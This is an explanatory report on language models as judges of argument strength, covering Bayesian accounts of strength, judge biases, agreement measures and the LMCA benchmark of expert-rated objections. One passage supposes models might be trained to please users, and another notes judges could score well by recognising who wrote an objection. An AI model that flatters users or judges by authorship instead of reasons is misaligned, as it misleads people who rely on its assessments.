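# How well language models judge the strength of arguments and objections

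## What makes an argument strong, and how a judge of arguments is tested

Researchers and companies use language models to judge arguments. A model may grade a student's essay, weigh an objection to a philosophical claim, pick the winner of a debate, or provide the scores used to train another model. A model in any of these roles is a model judge. The main attraction of model judges is their low cost. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a model's verdict costs orders of magnitude less than a human annotator's.

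A weak argument can be well written, and the good writing might mislead a model judge. Researchers have tested for this in many ways, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they define the right verdict differently. This report calls the text or claim under attack the position, and an argument against it an objection (some studies use "critique" or "counterargument").

### Strength, persuasiveness and truth

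An argument's strength is how much it should change a reader's beliefs. Its persuasiveness is how much it actually changes the beliefs or verdicts of the people or models that read it. Truth is a property of the conclusion, which can be true even when the arguments for it are bad.

An argument can be strong, be persuasive or have a true conclusion without having either of the other two properties. Suppose a company claims that its new drug is safe. Ten careful trials found no side effects, which is strong evidence, but the report is so hard to read that it doesn't persuade the regulators. Years later, doctors discover that the drug damages the liver in one patient in 50,000. The company's argument was strong, but it persuaded nobody and its conclusion was false. Suppose instead that a patient persuades the regulators by telling them that the drug gave her her life back. Her story is persuasive,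 though it has almost no bearing on safety. Finally, suppose an advocate argues that a second drug, which really is safe, must be safe because its name has six letters. (In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) imagines a voter choosing a candidate for this reason.) This argument is weak and persuades nobody, but its conclusion is true.

Hahn warns against measuring an argument's strength by how persuasive it is. Social psychologists who study persuasion often pretest arguments on a group of people to establish which ones are good, but this shows only which arguments that group found strong. Hahn compares the step from "this convinces people" to "this ought to convince people" with seeing litter on the street and concluding that one ought to litter.

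### Strength as a likelihood ratio

To say that the group was right or wrong, one needs a standard that does not come from the group. Hahn and her fellow psychologist Mike Oaksford take theirs from probability theory. A reader believes a claim C to some degree and then meets a reason or piece of evidence e. Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief the reader should hold afterwards, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

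odds after = odds before × P(e | C) / P(e | not C)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should leave the reader's belief unchanged. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it, and the evidence is stronger the further the ratio is from 1.

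If a safe drug always passes a trial and a dangerous one passes half the time, one clean trial has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of safety, and ten independent clean trials have a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If the company has run no trials, "nobody has found any side effects" is as likely for a dangerous drug as for a safe one, so the ratio is 1. The argument is worded the same way in every case. Textbooks call this pattern the argument from ignorance and list it as a fallacy, with the stock example that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that the ghost argument is weak because of its content, since we have little faith in our tests for ghosts and little prior belief in ghosts. A judge that marks arguments down for their form would therefore also mark down arguments based on good drug trials.

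The likelihood ratio also separates how much an argument changes a reader's belief, which Hahn and Oaksford call the argument's force, from how convinced the reader ends up. For example, the argument "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but has no force.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a position, which is odds of 4 to 1. She meets an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4, so the considerations it raises are four times as probable if the position is false as if it is true. Her odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If readers like her drop to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, they have treated the objection as though its ratio were about 1 to 9, and it is more persuasive than it is strong. If they drop only to 75%, it is less persuasive than it is strong.

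How confident a reader should be after hearing an objection depends on how confident she was before. An objection that should lower one reader's confidence from 50% to 20% should lower another's from 99% to only about 96%, yet both can agree on how strong the objection is. Hahn and Oaksford argue that, in general, people with different starting beliefs may rationally continue to disagree about a conclusion while agreeing on which reasons are stronger, unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves. This matters for testing judges because experts need not settle a controversy before they can rate the arguments in it.

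Hahn gives two reasons to accept probability as the standard. First, people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Second, following Bayes' rule keeps error as low as possible across all the ways the world might turn out, if error is measured by the squared distance between forecast and outcome (the Brier score). There is also some evidence that people reason roughly this way. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) tested whether people's judgements of three classic fallacies vary with the factors that matter in the Bayesian theory, and took the results to support extending Bayesian accounts of reasoning to argumentation.

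Critics object that the theory requires probabilities nobody has. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a coarse scale will often do, such as five points from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". That deals with precision, but it helps less when one hardly knows how to begin, as in estimating how probable our intuitions about trolley cases would be if utilitarianism were false. A second dispute concerns long arguments. If a conclusion needs three independent premises and each is 90% likely, probability theory makes all three together only 73% likely. The philosophers Douglas Walton and John Pollock hold instead that a deductive chain is as strong as its weakest link. Two judges could therefore agree on every step of an argument and still disagree about the whole. The likelihood ratio defines strength clearly, but no one can compute it for most arguments, so experimenters need a stand-in.

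### Rebutting and undercutting

An objection can rebut a conclusion or undercut the inference to it. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates these two kinds with swans. You have seen many swans, all of them white, and conclude that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony rebuts your conclusion because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from "Herbert says so" to "it is so". It gives you no reason to think that all swans are white, and Herbert might still be right by accident.

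The distinction limits how far an objection should move a reader. Suppose the reader at 80% started at 50% and moved because of a single argument with a ratio of 4 to 1. An objection that completely undercuts that argument cancels the ratio and returns her to 50%. It cannot by itself take her lower, as a rebuttal can, because it contains no evidence that the position is false. Readers who drop to 30% after a purely undercutting objection have mistaken a lack of support for evidence against the position. A judge that scores every successful objection as a refutation makes the same mistake.

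### Logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality

Most people who build datasets of rated arguments use ordinary rating scales. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) identifies the scheme in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) as the most widely adopted. That scheme is built from earlier theories of argument and has three main dimensions.

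Logical quality, or cogency, requires premises that are worth believing, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give it enough support. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is how well an argument persuades its target audience, and depends on credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, a fitting style and a sensible order. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how much an argument helps settle the issue in a way its audience can accept, which includes answering foreseeable counterarguments.

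Cogency is the closest of these to strength, and effectiveness means persuasiveness. Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of the scheme because its definition is unclear. They quote the rhetorical theorist Chaïm Perelman, who asked whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to.

Three experts applied the scheme to 320 short texts from debate websites, scoring each from 1 to 3 on fifteen dimensions. Their agreement was moderate. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the best-matched pair of experts reached only 0.51 for overall quality, 0.44 for cogency and 0.26 for emotional appeal. Just one text received the top score from a majority of the experts for answering foreseeable objections.

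The experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, perhaps because good reasons tend to persuade, or perhaps because the experts struggled to keep the two questions apart. Either way, a model that tracked only effectiveness would look like a fairly good judge of cogency on this corpus. To distinguish the two abilities, a test needs arguments that are strong but dull, or weak but well written.

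### How a model judge is run

An experimenter can ask the model to score a single text or to choose the better of two, which is called pairwise comparison. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairwise comparison for each of the three dimensions above, and pairs only arguments on the same topic. To turn many such verdicts into a ranking, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a number. For example, a text with a 3 should beat a text with a 1 in three out of four comparisons.

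Scores allow comparison across topics, but they depend on how harsh the judge is. Pairwise comparison avoids this dependence. With either method, the output is partly random, so the same judge with the same instructions may answer differently on a second run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this for pairwise verdicts with a flip rate, the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict. If ten runs produce seven votes for text A, two for B and one tie, the flip rate is 0.3.

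Judging texts in pairs can introduce an order effect, a change of verdict caused only by which text the judge reads first. The usual remedy is to show the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and declare a winner only if the same text wins both times. If the winner changes with the order, the experimenter can discard the pair or call it a tie. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adopts this protocol after a check on 1,120 pairs of answers. Reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the small model Llama 3 8B.

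The precaution is still necessary with newer models. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries without allowing ties. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, while choosing at random would change it on half. The favoured position also varies, so one cannot correct for the effect by assuming a direction. Earlier studies mostly found a preference for the first text, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. Of the 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second text both times in 794 and the first both times in one. All of these figures come from summaries and general answers, and the rates for arguments may differ.

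A judge that always preferred the longer text would be perfectly consistent and pass the order test, but it would still be a bad judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparison verdicts alone cannot settle whether a judge favours elaborate texts because they are better or because they are elaborate, since both explanations predict the same choices. Finding out which is true of a given judge requires an external standard. Among the fifteen judges the paper examines, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones.

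### Measuring agreement with a standard

Correlation measures whether the texts that score high with the judge also score high with the standard, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. It ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores, so a uniformly strict judge can correlate highly with human graders even if its marks are far below theirs. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average size of the judge's errors.

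Rank correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their sizes. One version, Kendall's tau, is based on how many pairs of texts the judge and the expert put in the same order. When there are no ties, tau is one minus twice the pairwise error rate, the share of pairs the judge gets backwards. For example, four objections make six pairs, so a judge that gets one pair backwards has an error rate of one in six and a tau of 0.67.

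Measures that use absolute scores can reward hedging. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, consider a judge that rates objections whose true scores are all 0 or 1, and gets 80% of them right. Its mean squared error is 0.20 if it answers with 0s and 1s, but falls to 0.16 if it answers with 0.17 and 0.83 instead, even though its judgement is no better. On their data, only a few frontier models of 2025 had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every objection the average score.

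For verdicts that fall into categories, such as weak or strong, the obvious measure is the percentage on which judge and expert agree. That flatters the judge when one category dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Suppose an expert and a model sort 100 objections:

| | Model: weak | Model: strong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: weak | 70 | 10 |
| Expert: strong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each calls 80% of the objections weak, so if they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A model that called every objection weak would also agree with the expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

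Raw agreement can be well above kappa in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators on intact medical concepts but 0.24 on altered ones, so a kappa describes a judge on a particular set of items. Correlation can also be much higher than kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Interpreting any of these figures also requires knowing how well human experts agree. If two experts reach only 0.5 with each other, a model at 0.5 is doing as well as a second expert would.

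### Four standards for the right verdict

Expert ratings come closest to measuring an argument's strength when nobody can settle the question. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 objections to positions in philosophy, AI safety and other fields, and rated them on a seven-part rubric. To check the ratings, four people scored the same 52 objections without seeing one another's scores (two more scored some of them), then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. By the end they largely agreed about an objection's strength even where they held opposite views of its conclusion, as one would hope on the Bayesian account. Three large disagreements remained, one of them over how compelling a thought experiment was. Expert ratings cannot reveal a blind spot that the experts share, and this group was small, with one person supplying about two thirds of the ratings.

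Crowd preference measures persuasiveness. It is cheap to collect, but Hahn's complaint about pre-tested arguments fully applies to it. It also depends on the crowd, since ratings of the same argument vary with the annotators' backgrounds, values and personalities. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers agreed only weakly on which speaker was more persuasive (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188), although the overall ranking of speakers stayed stable. A crowd can therefore give a steady measure of what persuades people on average. A model that matches this measure has learned what persuades people, which is useful but different from the skill of weighing reasons.

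A formal rule computes the verdict from a map of which arguments attack which. In the simplest cases, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it has been defeated. So when Simon's remark defeats Herbert's testimony, "all swans are white" stands again. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about whether it is raining, Pollock says we should believe neither. Anyone can check such a verdict, and it doesn't depend on style, so it is a good test of whether a judge can follow a long exchange. But someone first has to draw the map and decide whether Simon's remark is good enough to count as an attack. Hahn similarly criticizes theories that look only at an argument's structure, because they identify the parts without weighing them.

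In the known-answer method, the experimenter picks a question with a settled answer, hides the answer from the judge, and sees whether the arguments lead the judge to it. Much of the research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI by having two models argue before a judge, relies on this method. It needs no raters, but the result on a single question reveals little about an argument's strength, because a strong argument can favour a false conclusion, as the ten clean drug trials did, and because the judge may already have known the answer. Results over many questions reveal more, because a judge that weighs arguments correctly should be right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The method doesn't work for questions that have no answer anyone can look up, which are common in ethics and the philosophy of mind. Cooper and colleagues set out to rate objections because they wanted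 models to get better at those questions.

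## Rating objections to philosophical and AI safety positions

Each entry in Cooper and colleagues' Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of a position, an objection to it, and one or more expert ratings of the objection. A model judge rates the objection from the same two texts and scores well if its rating is close to the experts' ratings.

The entries deal with questions the researchers call conceptual. These have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer, which experiments could settle. The topics in LMCA include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

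The first version of the dataset, from September 2025, had 951 objections to 442 positions. The team adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and took most of the rest from coursework, older datasets and language models. Language models also wrote 478 of the objections. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 positions.

### Why rate arguments instead of conclusions

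LMCA rests on the premise that people can evaluate an argument about a philosophical question more easily, and with less controversy, than they can answer the question. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the theory that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Bob could object that in trolley cases, most people's view of an action seems to depend on more than its consequences, or that utilitarianism runs into problems with infinite amounts of wellbeing. People can see that both objections are sensible without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The trolley objection is more central to the theory, but the infinity objection is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition.

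The strength of an objection depends a good deal on context. If Alice had said she was only talking about a finite world, the infinity objection would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already discussed trolley cases, merely mentioning them again would be a weak objection. The researchers therefore ask raters to judge an objection against a full position text, and they expect this to get easier as the text includes more of the surrounding debate.

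The evidence for the premise is partly informal. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those arguments. The rating exercise tests the premise more directly, but its results are hard to interpret without knowing what the experts were rating.

### The seven dimensions

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

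| Dimension | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the objection refute the claims it attacks? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the objection is true? |
| Clarity | Can a reader who makes an effort pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? |
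| Single issue | Does it keep to one issue? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

"Strength" has a narrower meaning in this rubric than in ordinary use, because an objection can score high on strength by refuting something trivial. One example in the rubric is the position that AI agents are potentially very dangerous because they can remember everything. A critic replies by describing an agent that remembers a lot and is harmless. This refutes the claim that such agents must be dangerous, but the position is only that they might be. The objection gets a fairly high score for strength and a very low one for centrality.

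In the rubric's numerical example, a position relies on two independent claims, X and Y. Each is 50% likely, and either one would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. If an objection shows that X is false, the probability of Z falls to 50%. This is a loss of 25 of the original 75 percentage points, so the centrality of attacking X is one third. An objection that attacked both X and Y would have a centrality of 1.

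Suppose instead that the objection has a strength of 0.5, so it lowers the probability of X from 50% to 25%. The chance that X and Y are both false is then 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, which leaves Z at 62.5%. The position has lost 12.5 of its 75 percentage points, or one sixth, which equals the centrality (one third) multiplied by the strength (one half). The product of the two scores therefore measures how much of the position the objection refutes.

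When the position is itself an argument, the product is the share of the argument's effect that the objection removes. An objection can therefore get the maximum score by undercutting the argument, even if it gives no reason to think the conclusion is false. The ratings describe how much a reader should change their mind, as likelihood ratios do, but they are not likelihood ratios.

### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

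Raters often cannot tell whether an objection is a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one. Suppose someone argues that approval voting is bad because it fails a certain criterion, and the criterion turns out to be unimportant. The objection is central but weak if its target is the merit of approval voting, and peripheral but strong if its target is only the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. Either reading fits the text, but the product of centrality and strength should be the same for both.

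A real objection from the dataset shows the product at work. The position recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. It lists several advantages, including that voters can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The objector imagines a voter, also called Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. The natural vote is for both A and B. But if Alice is sure that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, so approval voting makes her think strategically after all. Four people rated this objection:

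| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper's and Finnveden's strength scores differ widely, but the products of their two scores are almost equal and their overall ratings are identical. Oesterheld's product is lower, so multiplying the scores does not remove every difference. The researchers found the ambiguity so common that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about either score alone, and they never grade a model on just one of them.

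All four raters gave this objection at least 0.94 for clarity and 0.96 for correctness. Its overall score was still only about 0.3, because it weakens only one of several advantages. A judge that scored objections on clarity and correctness would rate it much too highly.

### How much good writing counts

Several rules in the rubric keep how an objection is presented from affecting its strength score. "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same score if the reasons that follow are the same. Raters give no credit for an appeal to authority, such as the remark that most philosophers reject dualism, without a further argument. They also give no credit for a complaint that the position fails to justify its claims, unless the critic says which claims and what is wrong with them. The same applies to a point that anyone who held the position would already have taken into account, such as that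 a policy "could have other downsides".

Bad additions don't usually lower the product either. If nine tenths of an objection is mistaken arguments and the remaining tenth is a sound refutation, the product is as high as it would be for the refutation alone, but the correctness score is lower. A bad addition can lower the product if it changes what the sound part means.

The overall rating gives more weight to style. Raters start from the product and then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Insight and good writing might raise a middling objection from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation in a confused text might get 0.5 instead of 1. The main measures of model performance use this overall rating, so they do not test strength alone. A judge that ignored the quality of the writing would lose a little accuracy on LMCA.

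### Scoring a judge

Cooper and colleagues rank models by a weighted version of the pairwise error rate. Take two objections, i and j, to the same position. Let r be the expert's overall rating and m the model's, and suppose that the expert prefers i. The loss on the pair is:

- 0 if m(i) > m(j)
- (r(i) − r(j)) / 2 if m(i) = m(j)
- r(i) − r(j) if m(i) < m(j)

The score for a position is the average loss over all its pairs. The model's final score is the average of these position scores, and lower is better.

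For example, suppose an expert gives three objections 0.95, 0.35 and 0.05, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Pair | Expert's gap | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.60 | Right | 0 |
| First and third | 0.90 | Wrong | 0.90 |
| Second and third | 0.30 | Wrong | 0.30 |

The average loss is 1.20 / 3, or 0.40. A judge that guessed would lose half of each gap on average, which comes to 0.30, so this model does worse. The whole loss comes from the 0.9 it gave the worst objection.

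The weights reflect how sure one can be that the model made a mistake. If an expert gives two objections 0.45 and 0.43, the model is penalized only 0.02 for reversing their order, because such a small difference may be noise. The researchers compare only objections to the same position, so positions with one objection don't count. In 2025, 279 of the 442 positions had two or more objections.

A second measure, the custom weighted loss, compares the model's ratings directly with the human's. It is needed because a judge could rate every objection between 0.8 and 0.9 and still get a perfect ranking score, but those ratings wouldn't show whether a new objection is any good. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of ratings, weighted 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for the product of strength and centrality, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for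 dead weight and single issue. If the human gave a clarity score below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, because nobody can sensibly rate the strength of an objection they cannot understand.

The same formula can measure how far apart two people's ratings are. On the approval-voting objection, Cooper and Oesterheld differ by 0.06 on the overall rating and about 0.13 on the product, and agree on the rest, so their distance is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.13, or about 0.055.

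### Whether the experts agree

In the fullest test of agreement, several raters separately scored 52 objections to 19 positions, then discussed them at length. They were told to change a score only because of the arguments, and never just because others disagreed. The researchers used the average of the final ratings as the best available standard. On the custom loss, individual raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from this average before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, was 0.169 away.

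This comparison favors the experts because the average includes their own ratings. It is fairer to compare first ratings that two people gave independently, without discussion. On 209 objections, Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Cooper's, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. Alexander Kastner and Chi Nguyen had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the smaller sets they shared with Cooper, and GPT-5 was above 0.20 on both. All three experts therefore agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did, though it was the best model of 2025.

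Some of the early disagreement was carelessness. Cooper's first ratings on the test set were 0.123 away from the final average. She then rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and the distance fell to 0.077. She could consult model judges' verdicts while rechecking, but the team felt that looking again had helped much more than the models had. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because raters had misjudged by eye what share of the claims were true, and they usually resolved these gaps quickly.

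Differences in interpretation were harder to resolve. Raters disagreed about what a position was meant to establish and how much detail a critic must supply to refute it, and they had trouble deciding how much background knowledge to assume. One position in the dataset holds that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection to it appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. Many people find such views attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for them. A rater who takes the objection at face value will score it higher than one who considers those problems.

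Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another concerned an objection to the view that only active interference by other people can reduce a person's freedom, so poverty does not. The objector compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this objection 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

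The last disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The objection is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so raters could disagree about whether the proposer had already taken this into account or had ignored it.

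These results support the first half of the premise, that people can largely agree about arguments on disputed questions. There is less support for the claim that they agree more about arguments than about conclusions. That claim rests on the general state of philosophy and on cases such as one objection whose strength the raters agreed on although they held opposite views of its conclusion. Raters also can't judge an objection separately from their own views when it does little more than deny a contentious premise, such as that God exists, because they have to take a view on the premise. Cooper and colleagues found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation did, but they accept that other raters might have produced a different result.

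Most of the dataset depends on Cooper's judgement. She rated 946 of the first 951 objections, and the 2025 model rankings use only her ratings. A model can therefore rank higher by sharing her tastes, for instance about the two people without legs. In the August 2026 version, she still rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The number of second and later ratings rose from 507 to 679, but the average per objection fell from about 0.53 to 0.46.

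### Model scores in 2025

The researchers had reasons to doubt that more capable models would be better judges of philosophy. Companies might have trained them harder to please users, or made them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. In the event, newer and larger models usually did better. These are some of the weighted ranking errors from 2025, over 856 pairs of objections:

| Judge | Ranking error |
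|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so chance could explain the order of the top three but not the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

Guessing loses half of the expert's gap on average, so the random score implies an average gap of about 0.35. That is also the maximum error, the score of a judge that got every pair backwards. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is 23% of the maximum, compared with 50% for guessing. It had learned a good deal about what makes an objection good, but it still put many pairs in the wrong order. The weakest models tested, including GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than random.

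GPT-5 was about as far from Cooper on an average objection as her colleague Oesterheld was on an unusually contentious one. GPT-5's custom loss against Cooper's ratings averaged 0.211, while Cooper and Oesterheld were 0.225 apart on the relocation objection, one of the few that the experts never resolved.

### Model scores in 2026

More recent figures use a different scale, the LMCA score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Higher is now better, and random ratings would score zero. Unlike the ranking error, this score also compares objections to different positions, and it uses ratings from multiple experts where they are available.

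Even a perfect judge would score below 100, because the experts' ratings contain slips and arbitrary choices that insight could not predict. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the level of agreement between raters that such a judge would score about 85. A model could in principle score higher by learning the raters' personal habits, so a score above 85 would be suspicious.

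They report that the best models of August 2026 still scored well below 85. Extrapolating from past scores, they loosely expect models to begin approaching the ceiling about a year later.

The LMCA score is easy to confuse with the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines LMCA with two other tests and so can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to rating objections. LMCA makes up 60% of the Index, and 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model should never call "A and B" more probable than A. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, mostly about agents that face accurate predictions of their own behaviour or interact with copies of themselves. According to Epoch AI, guessing scores 40% on these questions and the ceiling is at or near 100%. Claude Fable 5 already gets 98% of them right.

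Claude Opus 5 had the highest Index score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6. The estimated ceiling is 91, based on a ceiling of 85 on LMCA, weighted 0.6, and 100 on each of the other two tests, weighted 0.2 each. Even with perfect scores on those two tests, Opus 5 would need 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6, so its LMCA score is between 56 and the estimated ceiling of 85.

Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the ranking error has fallen too. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a study of how to train models on the expert ratings, reports an error of 0.0501 for Claude Opus 4.8. The study used its own small sample, so this figure is not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 0.080, but a fall of this size fits the trend in the Index.

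Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helped to produce the benchmark on which one of them came first. The Index has six authors, four from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two from Anthropic, which published the announcement on its own research blog. One of the two, Ethan Perez, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since the researchers and their associates wrote the ratings and OpenAI's GPT-5 led the 2025 rankings. However, the team used its best model judges to select many of the model-written objections, and Cooper compared her ratings with those of the strongest judges and rechecked the biggest disagreements. Either step could slightly favour or disadvantage particular models. Outsiders have to request access to the data to check this.

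### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Reasoning through an objection before scoring it did not consistently improve models' ratings. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues compared ten models with counterparts that used a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Six did better with thinking, three did worse and one stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Nearly all the differences were small relative to the confidence intervals.

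The researchers' best guess was that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. Models typically made errors after very little thought, as when Claude Opus 4 gave a high rating to a bad objection to an argument about deriving "ought" from "is". Worked examples in the prompt could still lead models to reason much more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these errors.

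In a later result, however, step-by-step reasoning cut Opus 4.8's ranking error by nearly a quarter, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. It cut the error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, by only about 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

These experiments measured different things, however. The standard prompt in 2025 instructed every model to think step by step, so even the models without a thinking mode reasoned in writing before giving a score. That experiment therefore measured what extra, specially trained reasoning adds to ordinary written reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared written reasoning with none. In the version without reasoning, Qwen had to name a digit from 0 to 9, and the experimenters averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model that put 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 would score 7.4. These probabilities are not available for Opus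 4.8, so the experimenters asked it eight times for an immediate number from 0 to 99 and averaged the answers.

Some written reasoning may therefore help, with a special thinking mode adding little more. Alternatively, stronger models may make better use of reasoning than weaker ones did in 2025. A small sample and results for two models are not enough to decide between these explanations. Averaging probably doesn't explain the gain for Opus 4.8, since the version without reasoning was averaged over eight attempts and the version with reasoning over only three.

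The choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned in writing. Opus 4.8 without written reasoning (0.0651) did much better than Qwen with it (0.0997).

### Whether writing style gives the rating away

Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could predict many of the ratings in LMCA by recognising who wrote each objection, without following the arguments. The model-written objections are disproportionately weak, while the long objections that the researchers wrote, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. Authorship may also have influenced the raters, who could often tell who had written an objection even though this was hidden from them in all but some early ratings.

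The warning applies most clearly to judges trained on the dataset, because they can learn this pattern. A model that has never seen the ratings has no particular reason to rate long human-written objections highly, although it would score better if it happened to do so. If it instead favors the fluent prose that models write, the pattern lowers its score. The way the team chose the model-written objections makes this more likely, because they looked for ones on which the best judges disagreed and also included some that those judges had wrongly rated highly.

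*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests the warning. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on part of the dataset and tested it on the rest, using five different splits of the data. Training reduced the ranking error on every split and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. They then had the trained model rate reworded versions of the test objections. Its advantage over the untrained model should have shrunk if it had merely learned to recognise certain phrases, but the advantage remained, and it rated the reworded objections very close to the originals.

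Results were less consistent when the objections were translated into Mandarin, which changes every word. In two of the five divisions, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. This may be partly because the experimenters stopped training too early. When they trained for twelve passes through the data instead of three in one division, the error on English objections fell from 0.1106 for the untrained model to 0.0532, and the error on the Mandarin versions fell almost as far, from 0.0980 to 0.0547.

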